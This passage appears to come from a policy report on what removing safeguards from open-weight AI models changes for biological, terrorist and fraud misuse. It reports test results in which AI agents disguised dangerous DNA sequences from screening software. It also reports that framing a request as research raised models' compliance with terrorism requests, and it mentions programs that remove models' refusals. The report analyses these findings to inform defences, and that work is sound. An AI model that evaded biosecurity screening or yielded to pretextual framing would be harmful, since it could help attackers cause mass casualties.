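Reflection AI tested newer models, though only on planning. It gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the plans scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of all the points that group scored.

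The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot establish this. The trial had no group working without AI, and Beam refuses nearly two thirds of high-risk biology requests, so Beam may have withheld help that a safeguard-free copy would give. The average also matters less than usual here, because a biosecurity planner has to worry about the one person in ten who does far better than the rest.

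Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on attackers' lack of lab experience for protection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills, which take weeks or months to learn. Expert judgement, such as working out why an unfamiliar experiment failed, takes years. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that even basic skills are a real obstacle, since only 6% of participants had finished after eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. But complete beginners may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

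### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually needs to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Removing a model's refusals does not affect these checks.

The main weakness of DNA synthesis screening is that not every seller has to do it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how American screening began as a voluntary industry practice and has become a subject of executive and legislative action, with similar efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the new American policy covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover everyone else (*New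 U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy is therefore most likely to miss buyers who spend private money. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies would adopt screening without waiting for a treaty if they had to screen orders to sell in the United States.

AI could also make sequence checks less reliable. In a simulation, Reflection AI tested whether AI agents could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 did best, with an average of 46.2% of the available marks, and Beam scored 27.9%. AI judges awarded the marks and nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores don't show how often a real seller would be fooled. They are still a good reason to check customers as carefully as sequences, because disguising a sequence doesn't change who ordered it.

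Biosecurity planners also need defences in case an order gets through. Controls on laboratory materials can stop some attackers at a later stage, and disease surveillance can limit an outbreak. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data can help only with future models.

### What terrorists gain

Most terrorist attacks are technically simpler than making a biological weapon. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a benchmark that the London non-profit published in July to measure how models respond to people planning such attacks. Testers gave 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, almost 2,500 requests covering 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the non-profit had identified. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave none and some were presented as research. The testers put each request to each model once, in English and without jailbreaks, and compared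 the answers with what a web search would find.

The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the information. About a third of all answers gave a would-be attacker useful help beyond what an easy web search would provide.

Two safeguard-free models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% on average. Removing refusals therefore makes a clear difference to someone who asks bluntly, but less to someone who lies, since claiming a research purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42% with no change in the technical content. Refusal rates also varied by subject, at about 80% for explosives but only about a third for some simpler weapons.

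Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, so being hosted or open-weight did not determine a model's rank. However, Falcon3's refusals can be removed.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a minimum, because a real user can rephrase a request or ask follow-up questions. That is fair for what models will output, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the answers would make an attack more likely to succeed.

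The organisation has also recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals don't show whether the attackers needed AI, or how many used altered models. The most specific claim about an altered model is an unverified boast from a pro-ISIS chat room. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that a user there claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on an American building. NPR also notes that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots that have safeguards.

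An altered model's encouragement may matter more than its instructions. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully encourage users who talk about building a bomb. Hunter worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

When someone uses a private copy, no provider can notice such conversations and alert the police. This makes relatives, teachers and investigators more important, because they may notice a change in the person's behaviour. The user in the chat room attracted attention by writing to other people. An attacker still has to obtain a weapon or its materials, so controls on sales and reports of suspicious purchases work as before.

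### Why fraud depends on cost more than skill

A romance or investment scam can involve weeks of friendly messages before the scammer asks for money. Writing these messages takes little technical skill but a lot of time. A model can answer at any hour in the victim's language and refer to details from earlier conversations.

At Doubleword's prices for GLM-5.3 Flash, a scam that takes 1,000 replies would cost $0.80 to run if the model reads 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 100 tokens for each reply. Paying a person $3 an hour to write the same replies, at two minutes each, would cost $100.

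If each victim who pays loses $2,000, the human scammer needs one target in 20 to pay to cover the cost of the conversations, while a scammer using the model needs only one in 2,500. The assumptions are invented, but they show how cheap conversation lets scammers spend weeks on people who will almost certainly never pay, and so reach many more of the few who will.

Refusals do little to prevent this kind of fraud, because a message asking about somebody's day looks harmless. A hosted provider has a better chance of noticing that one account is holding thousands of similar conversations. Scammers can avoid that detection by running a private copy, and this may be a stronger reason to run one than avoiding refusals.

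There is little public evidence that scammers use models with their safeguards removed. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes them. This shows interest, but not that either user defrauded anyone. As with network attacks, private use would rarely become known.

A familiar voice on the phone is now weak proof of identity, but checks on money, accounts and phone lines still work:

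- Banks can delay a large first payment to a new recipient and warn the customer if the name on the account doesn't match.
- Platforms can limit how many strangers a new account may contact, and close groups of accounts that behave alike.
- Phone companies can block calls that display a false number and cut off lines that make calls in bulk.

None of these measures gives complete protection. A victim who trusts the scammer may ignore the bank's warning or lie about the reason for a payment.

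Banks' checks protect the customers whose payments they stop, but they may not make a cheap scam unprofitable. Raising the cost of reaching each target can do more to make it unprofitable. If a platform closed each scam account after it had reached only one person, and a replacement cost $5, the scammer in the example would need one target in 345 to pay instead of one in 2,500.

The hospital group faces a version of this threat when someone posing as a supplier asks it to send payments to a new bank account. Its finance staff should confirm every change of account by calling a number they already have on file, however convincing the request is.

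### Comparison with computer security

The table compares how much difference removing safeguards makes, not how much harm an attack could do. Biological threats deserve more attention than their row alone would justify, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

| Field | What removing safeguards changes | Strength of the evidence | Most important defence |
|---|---|---|---|
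| Computer security | A lot, because the model can do much of the attack with no provider watching | Strong on capability, but no proven break-in with a private, safeguard-free model | Fast patching and fewer exposed services |
| Biology | Little so far, because most open-weight models already answer | Strong on knowledge, mixed on practical help | Screening DNA orders and customers |
| Terrorism | Some, mainly for blunt requests and for users who want to avoid a provider's attention | One benchmark and an unverified claim of use | Controls on weapons and materials, and reports from people who know the attacker |
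| Fraud | Little for a single message, more for a large campaign | Weak, with one forum exchange about removing safeguards | Checks on payments and new accounts |
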